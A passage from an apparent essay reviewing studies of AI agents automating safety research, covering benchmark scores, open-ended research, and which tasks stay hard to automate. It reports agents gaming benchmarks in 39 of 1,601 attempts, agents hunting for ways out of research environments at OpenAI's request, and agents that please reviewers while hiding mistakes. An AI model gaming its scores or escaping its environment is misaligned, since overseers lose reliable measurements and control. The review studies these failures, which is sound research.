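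Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. Even a good suggestion for solving failures like these now seems fairly easy to replace.

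The experiment doesn't show the same for the choice of problem or measure, and the measures mattered a great deal. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods didn't carry over to the hidden one. Chen and colleagues therefore used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the scores with a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 60% of the gap to a perfect score on one and none on the other gets zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 30%. People chose what this score should reward, and the agents were good at raising it.

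The agents also tried to raise their scores by cheating, which the researchers caught in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and some built training data that imitated a benchmark. A flaw in the measure does more harm when agents can easily try hundreds of methods, because they are more likely to find it.

### Harder questions without a score

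Agents did much worse when nobody could give them a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model has learned to handle. The people who wrote the papers stated the questions without hinting at promising answers. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question.

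The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on this part. But the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after 5. When AI reviewers criticised the research, the agents added caveats instead of starting again.

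The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. A run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had very similar faults. The agents were given the research question, so the study doesn't show whether they could have found one worth asking. It does suggest that doing the experiments has become much easier than judging which results matter.

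OpenAI describes a similar division of work. *Research acceleration* (2026) says that "people still set our research priorities" and decide which ideas and results to pursue (also reported in Fortune, 2026). High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's coding agents produced, but this is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, since a decision that directs months of work may take one sentence. A company also has reasons to say that people are in charge. But OpenAI reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

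### Whether AI systems find problems themselves

There is some evidence that they do. When OpenAI asked its agents to break out of its research environments, they found flaws that were previously unknown. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, one agent made a small finding about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it behave badly much more widely. The agent found that training on the style of those answers alone didn't have this effect, a result the original authors thought was potentially interesting.

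On an optimistic reading, these are early discoveries. The agents already propose hypotheses like those of experts, and a human researcher's first finding is often just as small. Chen and colleagues didn't ask their agents to look for new failures, so the lack of any in their results is only weak evidence that the agents couldn't have found them.

The other reading is that a person had always named the kind of problem first. OpenAI's agents were looking specifically for ways out, and people already knew about emergent misalignment. Chen and colleagues write that their agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is too new to have a benchmark. They suggest training a model to predict the failures of each new generation of AI from what was known about the previous one, and building a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test. The model would automate part of discovery,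 and the system would automate part of formalization, but both are only proposals. Bowkis and colleagues likewise place agents that invent new research paradigms and measures at a later stage of automation.

The second reading fits the published evidence better for now, but it could soon be out of date. Researchers could test it by changing the design that Kirgis and colleagues used. Instead of giving agents the question from an unpublished safety paper, they could ask the agents to propose problems in the same area. Experts who didn't know where each problem came from could then compare the proposals with the paper's problem.

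### What automation makes cheaper

Infrastructure is the clearest case because much of it is engineering. Agents that can debug hardware and run hundreds of experiments can presumably write a test environment or a software library. But they can't release a company's model, and someone still has to check that a test measures what it should. Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark only after extensive validation, and note that benchmarks need new work as models improve. As programming takes less effort, a larger share of the work of building a tool lies in decisions that resemble formalization.

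OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. For example, a project might need one month to choose a problem, one to state it and ten to build and run the experiments. If agents did the experimental work ten times faster, the project would take three months instead of twelve, and choosing and stating the problem would take up two-thirds of the time instead of a sixth.

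A clear problem statement is also more useful when agents can start on it at once. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts can agree on whether someone has done it correctly, and fuzzy if they can't. Formalization can make part of a fuzzy task crisp. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about fuzzy tasks on which people's judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a test result implies about a much more capable system. Agents trained to satisfy human reviewers would tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. An agent might therefore produce formalizations easily while people still struggle to tell which ones state the right problem.

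Automating the search may not produce many independent searchers either. Agents that share the same training can share the same blind spots, so a thousand copies of one model may amount to far fewer than a thousand independent searchers. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach. When the researchers made agents discard proposals that weren't novel enough, the winning methods scored as more novel than the human ideas. The new method did much better than the usual one in broader tests of power-seeking, but worse in broader tests of sycophancy.
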